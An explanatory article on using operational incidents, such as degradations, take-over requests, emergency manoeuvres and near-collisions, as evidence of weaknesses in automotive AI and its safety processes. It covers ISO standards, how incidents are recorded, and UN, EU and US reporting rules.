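# Operational incidents and emergency manoeuvres as evidence of insufficiencies in automotive AI and its safety processes

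## What an incident can reveal about an AI driving system

An operational incident is an event in the real use of a vehicle that bears on safety, whether or not anyone is harmed. When AI drives the vehicle or assists the driver, the main kinds are degradation (the system continues with reduced capability), take-over requests (the system signals the human to resume driving), emergency manoeuvres, near-collisions and collisions. Before releasing a vehicle, the manufacturer argues that it is safe enough, based on beliefs about how well the engineers built the system, how its safeguards will perform and how people will use it. An incident can show that one of those beliefs was wrong, but it is hard to find out which one, partly because a vehicle can behave dangerously even when every part of it works.

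### Who drives, and where

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) adopted in ISO 21448.

| Level | Conditions of use | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Stepping in at a fault or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Does not apply | Human | Human | Human |
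| 1, driver assistance | Limited | Human and system share it | Human | Human |
| 2, partial | Limited | System | Human | Human |
| 3, conditional | Limited | System | System | A human who is ready to take over |
| 4, high | Limited | System | System | System |
| 5, full | Unlimited | System | System | System |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so the human has to supervise throughout, even when a Level 2 system controls both lane position and speed. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task and is called an automated driving system (ADS). Automatic emergency braking does not fit neatly into these levels because it acts only briefly, when a collision looks imminent, but it depends on the same kind of perception and is also covered by ISO 21448.

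The "limited" conditions in the table are the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the manufacturer specified the system. For example, the ODD of a hands-off motorway feature might be divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds.

Driving systems use machine learning in several places. Engineers usually divide driving into perception (what is around the vehicle), prediction (what other road users will do next), planning (what the vehicle should do) and control (turning the plan into steering and braking). Instead of writing out rules for a learned component, engineers choose a type of model and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Perception relies heavily on convolutional neural networks, a type of model that suits images. For prediction, *AI Safety Assurance for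 Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) lists convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers and, more recently, large language models, sometimes in combination. It also describes "end-to-end" designs, which use machine learning for the entire driving task.

An error means something different in perception, prediction and planning. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that perception has a ground truth, such as whether a pedestrian was there. Prediction has no such ground truth, and a typical error is to leave out a likely future, such as another vehicle turning. A plan can only be judged better or worse against a desired driving policy. An investigator can therefore check a missed pedestrian against the video, but can call a plan bad only by relying on a policy that somebody chose.

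### Dangerous behaviour with nothing broken

Conventional safety engineering for car electronics guards against faults such as a short circuit, a corrupted memory cell or a programming mistake. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as specified. ISO explains that this assumption fails for systems that have to sense their surroundings, because the function may be unable to perceive the scene correctly, may cope badly with small variations in sensor input or weather, or may make decisions that surprise the people around it. These problems can occur without a fault, and ISO notes that they matter particularly where machine learning is used.

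ISO calls the underlying gap a functional insufficiency. It can be an insufficiency of specification, meaning the specification is wrong or incomplete. For example, the specification of a sign reader may omit an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot handle it. The gap can also be a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as the range of a sensor. Developers may or may not know about an insufficiency before release.

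Machine learning makes unknown insufficiencies harder to find. In a conventional design, engineers state their assumptions explicitly. Ullrich and colleagues argue that in a learned system the assumptions are implicit in the model's architecture and training data, and that assumptions about where the system may operate are implicit in the test data. These assumptions become apparent when someone compares the system's behaviour, or the data it encounters on the road, with the data the developers collected.

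A functional insufficiency does no damage until a triggering condition activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima follow the steps for a car that approaches a stationary vehicle:

1. The car's object detector finds obstacles less reliably than it should. This is the functional insufficiency.
2. The stationary vehicle looks unusual, or the weather is bad. This is the triggering condition.
3. The detector reports nothing ahead. Such a wrong output of a single component is an output insufficiency.
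4. The car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. A vehicle blocks the lane, so the lack of braking can now cause a collision. On an empty road it would have had no consequence.
6. Harm follows unless someone prevents it. The driver may brake, or the vehicle in front may pull away.

Steps 1 to 4 are the same whether the car crashes or the driver brakes late and avoids a crash. A harmless incident can therefore expose the same cause as a fatal one, and there are usually more harmless ones to learn from.

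Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that ISO's model of cause and effect lacks a notion of time, which matters when reading a log. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If its camera delivers twenty images a second, the car travels 1.5 metres during one missed detection, and slightly harder braking afterwards makes up for it. It travels 60 metres during two seconds of missed detections. Danger therefore depends on the pattern of errors over time relative to the distance left, and a single wrong frame is weak evidence of it.

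The circumstances of the scene can also contribute to an incident in different ways. Low grip on the road can turn a failure to brake into a crash, but it does not alter the camera image and so cannot explain the failure to brake. The colour of the stationary vehicle does alter the image, so it might explain the failure, but a single event is often not enough to tell whether it did.

At Level 2, the driver's behaviour can also contribute to an incident. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. For harm to occur, one triggering condition has to cause a wrong trajectory, the driver has to be inattentive, and a separate triggering condition has to stop the camera from detecting the inattention. Such a crash involves two functional insufficiencies in two components. ISO classes the driver's inattention as indirect misuse because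 it does not cause the wrong trajectory but leaves no one to correct it. Direct misuse can itself be the trigger, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the vehicle fails to react to a stop sign.

### Which ISO document covers which risk

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns the risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random hardware failure or a systematic fault in hardware or software. ISO 21448, in its June 2022 edition, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns the risk from functional insufficiencies, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262, cyberattacks (covered by ISO/SAE 21434) and deliberate abuse. In the example above, a failed camera would fall under ISO 26262, while a working camera whose detector misses the stationary vehicle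 falls under ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, concerns AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO distinguishes from a full International Standard. ISO (2024) describes it as tailoring or extending ISO 26262 for AI that malfunctions and ISO 21448 for AI with functional insufficiencies. Its abstract lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements together. The specification also applies beyond driving automation. For example, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which is outside ISO 21448 because that standard is about awareness of the surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned estimate of a battery's charge, on the ground that a system without complex sensors needs only those two.

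A case worked through at the chipmaker Qualcomm in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two older standards can diverge on one scenario. A Level 2 feature lets the driver go hands-off on motorways. The car is on a motorway-like road close to a motorway, but the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, so the system offers the feature and the driver accepts. The vehicle then computes a wrong trajectory, leaves its lane and hits something, even though nothing has broken.

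Under ISO 26262, engineers rate such a hazard by the severity of the injuries, the exposure (how likely the situation is) and the controllability (how well people can avert the harm). Together, these ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D or, below those, the label QM ("quality management"), which carries no special safety requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues arrived at QM, reasoning that a Level 2 driver is responsible for switching the feature on in the right place. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings call for an assessment of the remaining risk, because both are above zero. In the paper's rating table, raising the exposure by one class or making the event one class harder to control would change QM to level A. Both ratings are beliefs about real use that incidents can show to be wrong. The case is a constructed example for which the paper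 has no field data, and the paper assumes for the sake of argument that the remaining risk is too high.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800, the newest document, assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It says this has not been done for Level 3 systems. If so, an incident may reveal a wrong output when there is no agreed figure for how often such an output is tolerable. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) judges both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

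ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 it registered a project for the first part of a successor series, on definitions and concepts. The scope of that series uses just the term "AI errors", so some of the current vocabulary may be dropped.

Both newer documents also cover operation after release. Clause 13 of ISO 21448, on the operation phase, was added in the 2022 edition. It has sections headed "Topics for observation" and "SOTIF issue evaluation and resolution process", and according to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, issues found in operation go back into the safety process that produced the design. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation. The public contents list shows sections on planning, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument (the structured case that the AI system is safe), technical safety measures, misuse prevention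 in the field, field data collection, field risk evaluation, countermeasures, and "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a developer must have ways to respond to unacceptable risks in the field and must obtain a new approval for a modified AI system before it returns to the road.

### What an event can put in doubt

An incident can count against three different things, and they call for different repairs.

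Development measures are the steps engineers take to reduce risk while building the system, such as rules for collecting data, labelling, training or testing. Suppose a vehicle ignores an uncommon road sign because the sign was never in the specification, so nobody gathered pictures of it or tested for it. The incident casts doubt on the procedure that produced the specification and the data. Adding the sign would fix only this failure, and it is more important to find out whether the procedure missed other signs.

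Architectural measures are parts of the design that detect, limit or compensate for errors, such as an additional sensing channel or a runtime monitor, which checks outputs while the vehicle drives. In the hands-off case, Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the vehicle confirm its position by satellite, camera and radar together. If a car with this arrangement still offered the feature on the wrong road, the channels may have been less independent than the designers supposed, perhaps because they all relied on the same outdated map.

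Usage assumptions are beliefs about who will use the system, where and when they will use it, and how they will behave. The QM rating above depended on the assumption that the driver will know where the feature is allowed. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves doubt this, because drivers may be unaware of the conditions in the ODD. A usage assumption can fail even when the vehicle does exactly what its developer intended. ISO observes that intended behaviour may not match what the driver expects.

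ISO/PAS 8800 partly reflects the same division. The title of its Clause 10 groups architectural and development measures together, while misuse prevention comes under operation. An annex to ISO's August 2024 draft gives examples, including robust learning and training-data augmentation as training measures and redundancy as an architectural measure.

Real events usually fall into more than one category. Abbaspour and colleagues traced the hands-off scenario through a tree of causes to a latent problem in what the model had learned. A collision on that road would therefore call into question the training, the lack of a cross-check on position, and the assumption about drivers. An investigator who stops at the first of these will leave the other two unfixed. More thorough search methods exist, but the investigator has to specify what to look for, and the choice of remedy depends on what is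 found. Ullrich and colleagues write that when observation contradicts an assumption, the developer can narrow the scope of the system until the assumption holds, or change the method. In the hands-off case, narrowing the scope might mean blocking the feature near parallel roads, and changing the method might mean retraining the model that locates the car.

### One event, two readings

The main difficulty in using incidents as evidence is that one event may show both a protection working and the weakness that made it necessary. For example, if a car brakes hard and stops short of a pedestrian, the emergency braking worked, but the incident is also evidence that the planner should have slowed the car earlier.

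In ISO 21448, a multiple-point functional insufficiency is a weakness in one element that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses in others. If a detector misses an obstacle that the radar picks up, the vehicle behaves safely, but the detector's weakness remains. Safety then depends on the radar alone, at least for that kind of obstacle, and collision counts would not show this.

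Runtime monitors routinely produce evidence about both themselves and the AI they check. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a framework called FAME, in which a monitor keeps the output of an AI component within fixed limits, regardless of the component's internal workings. The monitor logs each violation, and engineers use the log to refine the model or the safety specification. Each entry is therefore evidence that the monitor works and, usually, that the model is flawed. However, the limit may have been too strict and the output harmless, in which case the entry is evidence of a flaw in the specification rather than in the model or the monitor's mechanism.

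Counting such events does not remove the ambiguity. In the requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues drafted for the hands-off feature, the vehicle alerts the driver and slows down when its confidence of being inside the ODD falls below 0.80. They suggest raising the threshold to 0.85 if the risk proves too high in validation. On the same roads, with the same detector, the stricter setting produces at least as many take-over alerts. A fleet's incident count could therefore rise because its manufacturer had made the cars more cautious. It could also fall because the detector had improved, or because the monitor had started failing to flag the detector's errors.

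## How incidents are detected, recorded and reported

A vehicle with several cameras produces far more data than its mobile connection can carry, and most of that data shows ordinary driving. Manufacturers therefore program the vehicle to save moments that look unusual and discard the rest. These choices affect every incident count, because engineers can rarely examine an event the vehicle did not save.

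### From the trigger to the archive

A trigger is a rule that marks a moment for saving. Common triggers fire when:

- the vehicle brakes or swerves harder than a set limit;
- the driver takes over, or the system asks the driver to;
- two sensors disagree, for example when the radar reports an object and the camera's detector does not;
- a runtime monitor flags an output, or the system enters a degraded mode;
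- an airbag deploys, or someone in the vehicle presses a button to report a problem.

Sensor disagreement is an especially useful trigger because it can reveal a weak detector even when the radar compensates for the missed detection and the car does not brake hard enough to set off another trigger.

The cause of an incident usually occurs some seconds before a trigger fires. The on-board computer therefore keeps the latest data in a ring buffer, a block of memory in which new data continually overwrite the oldest. When a trigger fires, the computer copies the buffer to permanent storage and continues recording for a short time. The length of the buffer limits what an investigator can find out. If the detector lost track of a cyclist fifteen seconds before the car swerved and the buffer holds ten seconds, the recording shows the swerve but not the moment the detector lost the cyclist.

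The vehicle can then send a short message with the time, place and type of trigger. The camera and radar recordings are much larger, so the vehicle may send them only when it reaches a fast connection or when an engineer requests them. If they never arrive, the company can count the event but may be unable to explain it.

The next step is triage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe triage for AI systems in general as separating false alarms from real incidents and giving each incident a severity level, so that it reaches the right people. They warn that large numbers of alerts burden the people who check them. A vehicle fleet operator could reduce the number of alerts by raising the trigger threshold, but would then miss some real incidents. For example, raising a hard-braking trigger from 4 to 6 m/s² would spare reviewers many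 harmless stops at traffic lights, but it would also exclude a case in which the car braked at 5 m/s² because it had detected a pedestrian late.

The archive needs context as well as sensor data. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving organisational context, including design changes made after release, documented safeguards and registers of assumptions about risk. For a vehicle, useful context also includes the software and map versions and the sensor calibration. An engineer needs the software version to tell whether a later update has already removed the weakness. The register of assumptions makes it easier to see which assumption the event contradicts.

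### Crash recorders and automation recorders

Regulators distinguish the event data recorder (EDR) from the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and an investigator with data from only one may lack information needed to understand the incident.

An event data recorder (EDR) records the mechanics of a crash. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) governs its approval and comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international negotiations on vehicle rules. A typical EDR saves data when an airbag deploys or when the vehicle's speed changes by more than about 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds (an abrupt change that engineers call delta-V). It keeps about five seconds of data from before the impact, including speed and the use of the brake and accelerator. It also records the severity of the impact and the state of the seat belts and airbags.

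The delta-V threshold excludes almost every incident without a collision, because even full braking at 10 m/s² changes a car's speed by only 5.4 km/h in 150 milliseconds. A recorder that relies on this threshold therefore stores nothing when a car stops just short of a pedestrian.

A DSSAD records whether the automated system or the human was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, an older regulation on automated lane keeping, requires time-stamped entries when the automated system switches on or off, issues a transition demand (the UN term for a take-over request), begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimal risk manoeuvre, or detects a severe failure. The DSSAD makes these entries even when there is no collision, but the entry for an emergency manoeuvre does not include the cause.

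UN Regulation No. 185, the new general regulation on automated driving systems, is likely to make incident records more detailed. GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue of regulatory documents on vehicles, lists a correction to the draft in *ADS* (2026). The correction makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. The seven seconds before the event, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres, are long enough to show a pedestrian stepping into the road. They would probably be too short for the hands-off case in section 1, where the car misidentified the road it was on, because that error could have begun minutes earlier.

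Images are useful because they do not depend on how the perception software interpreted the scene. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom made proposals, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on how the DSSAD should record "detected objects". A list of detected objects lets an investigator check whether the planner responded properly to what the detector reported. If the detector missed a cyclist, the cyclist will not be on the list but may be visible in the images. An investigator therefore needs both the list and the images to distinguish a perception error from a planning error.

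Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that end-to-end systems give little insight into how the model reached a decision, which complicates the analysis of accidents. The recorder can preserve the model's inputs and outputs, but the model may not produce a list of objects, the intermediate step that an investigator would normally check.

At Level 2, the vehicle is also limited in what it can record about the driver's attention. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, states that driver monitoring looks for physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. A driver whose eyes were on the road for the ten seconds before a crash may have been thinking about something else, so a log of where the driver was looking is weak evidence on whether the assumption of an attentive driver held.

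### Failures that leave no record

Suppose a car fails to detect a cyclist and overtakes at 50 km/h with 40 centimetres to spare. Because the cyclist was not detected, the planner did not slow the car or move it over, so there was no hard braking. The software calculates distances only to detected objects, so it did not calculate the distance to the cyclist either. The log therefore contains no record of a near-collision.

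If a car's detector misses a cyclist and the car passes without a collision, there is no hard braking to trigger a recording. Engineers call this a silent failure. With a slightly better detector that found the cyclist late, the car would have braked hard and saved a recording. A better detector can therefore produce more recorded near-collisions than a worse one. A low count is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the system detects the people around it.

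Automatic monitoring also misses incidents outside the car industry. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. This shows how much automatic monitoring can miss even in an industry that monitors its own computers continuously. The percentage does not carry over to cars, where a failure may last two seconds and be seen only by, for example, a cyclist.

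One way to find silent failures is offline re-perception, in which engineers run stored sensor data through a larger perception model in a data centre. This model can spend minutes on a scene that the car had to interpret in a fraction of a second. It can also use later images. If a smudge at 60 metres is clearly a cyclist at 10 metres, the model can trace the cyclist back through the earlier images. Engineers can then compare the results with what the car detected at the time to find objects it missed and calculate how closely it passed them.

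Re-perception runs a larger model on recorded sensor data, so it only works on data that was kept. If a company stores only what its triggers saved, the larger model cannot find a cyclist the car passed without detecting, because no trigger fired. The larger model may also miss the same things as the car's own model, particularly if engineers trained both on the same labelled examples. If low sun blinded the camera, no later analysis can recover the cyclist from the images.

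Running a second model in the background, often called shadow mode, avoids part of the storage problem. The second model processes the live sensor data but has no control over the vehicle, and the computer saves a recording when the two models disagree. The comparison covers every kilometre the car drives, but the second model has to fit into the car's spare computing capacity, and a disagreement does not show which model was right. If the second model is a planner, the recording also cannot show how other road users would have reacted to its plan, because they reacted to what the car actually did.

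Unlike both of these methods, random sampling does not depend on a model detecting something. The company saves randomly chosen stretches of driving, and people or larger models review them. Suppose the car dangerously misses a cyclist once in every 1,000 hours of driving. If the misses occur independently, a random sample of 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of containing none (e⁻¹). It takes about 3,000 hours to bring that chance down to 5% (e⁻³). A fleet that drives 5,000 hours a day and keeps 1% of them would need 60 days to collect 3,000 hours. Random sampling suits frequent errors and gives an estimate of their rate that the triggers have not distorted, but it is almost useless for an error that occurs once in a million hours.

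Some evidence of incidents comes from sources independent of the vehicle's sensors and software. In Austin in 2025, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's driverless cars passing while the buses were stopped for children. Police reports, passengers' complaints and video from other vehicles can also reveal behaviour that the driving system treated as normal. These sources have their own biases, because buses cover certain streets at certain times, passengers complain about what frightens them, and a cyclist may not know which company's car came too close.

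When two sources record some of the same events, a method that biologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose that, on the same streets in the same month, the triggers found 40 close passes, outside witnesses reported 25, and 10 were in both lists. The triggers found 10 of the 25 that witnesses reported, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all close passes, there were about 100, and 45 are in neither list. The estimate assumes that the two sources miss events independently. If the most dramatic events are more likely to appear in both lists, the true total is higher than 100.

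### What manufacturers have to report

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two texts take effect in different ways.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. The draft will fail only if more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 Agreement object. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

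Global technical regulation (GTR) No. 26 imposes no duty on a manufacturer until a country adopts it. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, once a vote establishes a GTR, each party to a separate 1998 agreement should begin incorporating some or all of it into national rules, or explain in writing why it cannot. The United States is a party to that agreement, but NHTSA's current project is to update its voluntary guidance, with comments open until 31 July 2027.

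Both texts depend unusually heavily on field reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reproduces session minutes in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. If the reports are poor, the authority loses one of the main checks on an approval it has already granted.

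Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation that commented on the draft GTR, describes three tiers of reporting by manufacturers to the authority: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The recipient under Regulation No. 185 is the authority that approves the vehicle type, while under the GTR it depends on how each country adopts the text.

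Deciding which events belong in these tiers is difficult. A proposal catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs classes collisions as critical occurrences. Manufacturers must also report failures to meet the regulation's requirements for the driving system, and the drafters disagreed about whether to list a collision as an example of such a failure. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would remove the example, because the automated vehicle does not cause every collision and cannot avoid every person who suddenly appears in front of it. This seems right, because the authority would still receive the report and nobody would have assigned a cause before the investigation.

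GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for manufacturers to report degradations or performance limits that affect driving within the ODD, if the events behind them present an unreasonable risk or exceed the expected variability. A planned slowdown in heavy rain would probably not need to be reported. Reporting would therefore depend heavily on the manufacturer's own expectations, so a company that predicted frequent degradation may have less to report than one that predicted little, even if their cars behave identically.

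The rules on stopping have a similar gap. A manufacturer must report when the vehicle fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the safer state in which a minimal risk manoeuvre is meant to end. In an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International explained that the text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches this condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. On that reading, a driverless car that stops across a tram line has reached the condition, so this rule alone would not require a report.

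In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. According to the recitals, manufacturers must have a safety management system and demonstrate in their documentation that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. The regulation already applies, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026.

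UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance systems and has been in force since 22 September 2024, treats in-service monitoring by the manufacturer as part of assessing a system. It defines an "occurrence" as any safety-related action or event involving an equipped vehicle, which can include a near-collision. The term "safety-critical occurrence" covers only collisions that happen while the system is in "On" mode and that either injure someone who then needs medical assistance or deploy an airbag, a non-reversible restraint or a device that protects pedestrians.

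The vehicle can detect a deployed airbag, but it cannot detect whether a cyclist it knocked over later saw a doctor. The manufacturer learns this only if somebody reports it. The definition is therefore likely to capture crashes that injure people inside cars more completely than those that injure people outside them.

Regulation No. 171 also defines "imminent" collision risk in a way that would suit a near-collision trigger. The risk is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent the collision. For a car travelling at 108 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, ignoring reaction time, the risk is imminent at any distance under 90 metres. However, the definition of a safety-critical occurrence does not use this criterion, so an event in which a car brakes at 8 m/s² and misses a pedestrian does not count as one.

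In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 assistance. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days to report a crash in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. Companies with automated driving systems report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

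The American order counts a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, while Regulation No. 171 counts it only if the system was on at the moment of the collision. If a driver switches the assistance off two seconds before hitting a parked car and the airbag deploys, the crash is reportable in the United States but is not a safety-critical occurrence under Regulation No. 171. If the driver only brakes, and this puts the system on stand-by, the crash counts under both, because the UN definition of "On" includes stand-by.

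As of early 2025, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report each collision within ten days. They also had to report disengagements once a year. A disengagement occurs when the automation switches off because of a failure or because the test driver has to take control. The number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed overhauling these rules.

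The following table shows how four of these regimes treat incidents that do not end in a collision.

| Regime | Degradation | Take-over request | Emergency manoeuvre | Near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | If it exceeds what is acceptable, or the vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition | If it shows a failure to meet a requirement | If it shows a failure to meet a requirement | If it shows a failure to meet a requirement |
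| UN Regulation No. 171 | May be an occurrence, but not a safety-critical one | May be an occurrence, but not a safety-critical one | May be an occurrence, but not a safety-critical one | May be an occurrence, but not a safety-critical one |
| US Standing General Order | No | No | No | No |
| California testing rules, early 2025 | Only if it led to a disengagement | If the test driver took control | Only if it led to a disengagement | Only if it led to a disengagement |

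Weak coverage of near misses is common in AI regulation. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses, whereas other high-risk industries systematically collect data on them. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the UN rules on automated driving also include leading indicators, which measure what comes before a crash, such as near misses and risky behaviour.

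### Why the counts do not compare

Suppose company A reports 20 hard-braking incidents in a year and company B reports 30. If A's cars drove 2 million kilometres and B's drove 6 million, A had 10 incidents per million kilometres and B had 5, so B had the lower rate despite reporting more incidents. Consumer Reports argues that crash counts without such exposure data are not enough for an informed evaluation of safety, and wants companies to report the distance they drive with the automated system engaged.

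Incident counts cannot be interpreted from distance alone, because a car has far more chances to hit a pedestrian in a million kilometres of city-centre driving than in a million kilometres on a dry motorway. A company can also lower its incident rate by withdrawing its cars from difficult streets, which may be a sensible safety measure but does not show that the driving software has improved.

The companies may also have set different thresholds. If A counts braking above 4 m/s² and B counts braking above 6 m/s², they are counting different events under the same name. Even the UN rules allow such differences. For larger buses and heavier goods vehicles, a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that manufacturers could set their own delta-V trigger for a critical occurrence but would not have to. The European Commission has since proposed delta-V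 thresholds for every vehicle category and measurable criteria for each class of occurrence.

Other definitions are still unsettled. In October 2026, the United Kingdom listed problems in the new UN texts, including an illogical definition of "critical occurrence", missing rows in the reporting templates, and undefined units and calculations. Until the drafters correct these problems, two manufacturers acting in good faith could interpret the same form differently.

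Companies also differ in how well they can find out about incidents. A robotaxi operator retrieves its own vehicles every day and can inspect them. A manufacturer of private cars with Level 2 assistance depends on the car's mobile connection, the owner's consent and whatever police or lawyers send it. If one manufacturer's cars transmit crash data automatically and another's do not, the first manufacturer's cars will appear to crash more often. This bias is worst for minor events, because manufacturers usually learn of fatal crashes some other way.

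Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure should count as one incident or many. If fifty cars brake for the same misleading roadside poster, one company might file a single report and another might file fifty. A single report shows the cause more clearly, while fifty better show how often people were exposed to it. A useful report would record both the one cause and the fifty occurrences.

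The American order has also allowed companies to redact the software version, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the written account of the crash, by claiming that these are confidential. An outsider comparing two crashes with these fields redacted cannot tell whether the software was updated between them or whether either vehicle was outside its ODD. The regulator can read the full report, so redaction hinders independent researchers more than official investigators. But the regulator still depends on companies to report honestly. Cruise's first report of a 2023 crash omitted that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

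A company can still learn from its own event counts over time if it keeps the triggers, the software that evaluates them and the mix of roads constant, or corrects for changes in them. Comparing companies requires common definitions, exposure broken down by road type, and an estimate of how many events each company fails to detect.

### The case for confidentiality

The strongest reason to keep incident reports confidential is that confidentiality may make them better. Engineers who expect a journalist or an opposing lawyer to read their account have a reason to write as little as possible. Aviation has long used confidential reporting schemes to learn about mistakes that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Publication can also put diligent companies at a disadvantage, because a company that looks hard for near-collisions will publish more of them than one that does not.

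Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, and competitors can learn a good deal about a system's design from a detailed account of where it fails. The recordings also show people who never agreed to take part, including pedestrians, other drivers and passengers on private journeys. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when organisations replace names with pseudonyms, and cite research on attacks that reverse this protection.

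Against this, Consumer Reports argues that the public needs the information to hold companies to account. It wants each report to state whether the system left its ODD, whether a relevant failure occurred, whether the system asked a human to intervene or began moving to a minimal risk condition, and whether a remote operator was involved. It also wants state and local authorities to keep their access to operational data. In its survey of 2,228 US adults in January 2026, 89% supported mandatory reporting to regulators of collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. The question was about reporting to regulators, so the result does not show that people want every report published.

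Secrecy is much easier to justify for some parts of a report than for others. Video of a passenger is private, and a detailed analysis of a detector's weaknesses may be a trade secret. It is harder to justify withholding the distance driven, the threshold of a trigger or a yes-or-no answer about the ODD, which outsiders need to interpret a count of incidents. The European Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for sharing field data under the UN regulations, and the United Kingdom has criticised the existing provisions as too limited in scope.

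## Degradation and minimal risk manoeuvres

A vehicle usually logs each degradation, because its software has to detect a problem before it can limit what the vehicle does. Engineers can therefore count degradations much more easily than silent failures, but they have to know how the software detects problems to interpret the count.

### How the software detects a problem

Self-diagnosis looks for faults. Components send regular signals to show that they are running, and the software checks temperatures, voltages and sensor calibration against limits. When a check fails, the software often latches the failure, keeping the warning set even if the symptom goes away. A camera with a loose connector may work again for a minute, but the vehicle should not resume normal driving on that basis.

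Self-diagnosis does not help when the camera works but the detector misses a pedestrian. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 2,500 disengagements from California's 2021 reports and found that functional insufficiencies caused five times as many as faults did. The data are old, and companies described their disengagements in varying detail, so the ratio may not hold for today's fleets. The finding still explains why developers also monitor the AI's output.

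An automated car can use estimates of its AI's uncertainty to decide when to drive more cautiously. A detector usually gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the objects that score 0.9 are real. Neural networks' scores are often too high, so engineers may train several networks separately and compare their outputs. If five networks place a cyclist within 20 centimetres of the same spot, the position is probably accurate. If their estimates are 3 metres apart, the car should slow down or leave more room. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, which this comparison would miss.

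Another check looks for unfamiliar inputs. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, *x*, that describes its features. Engineers calculate the average of these lists over the training data, *μ*, and their covariance, *Σ*, which describes how the features normally vary together. A common measure of unfamiliarity is the squared distance

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

A deviation counts as large if the feature rarely varied that much in training. When D² exceeds a chosen threshold, the software treats the scene as unfamiliar. But D² measures novelty, not danger. A harmless lorry with strange paint may push D² over the threshold, while a child half hidden behind an ordinary parked car may leave it below.

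ODD monitoring compares current conditions with the specified ones, using the map, speed, rain sensor and visibility estimates. It depends on the quality of those inputs. In the hands-off case in section 1, the car had misidentified its road, so a monitor using the same position would not have detected a problem.

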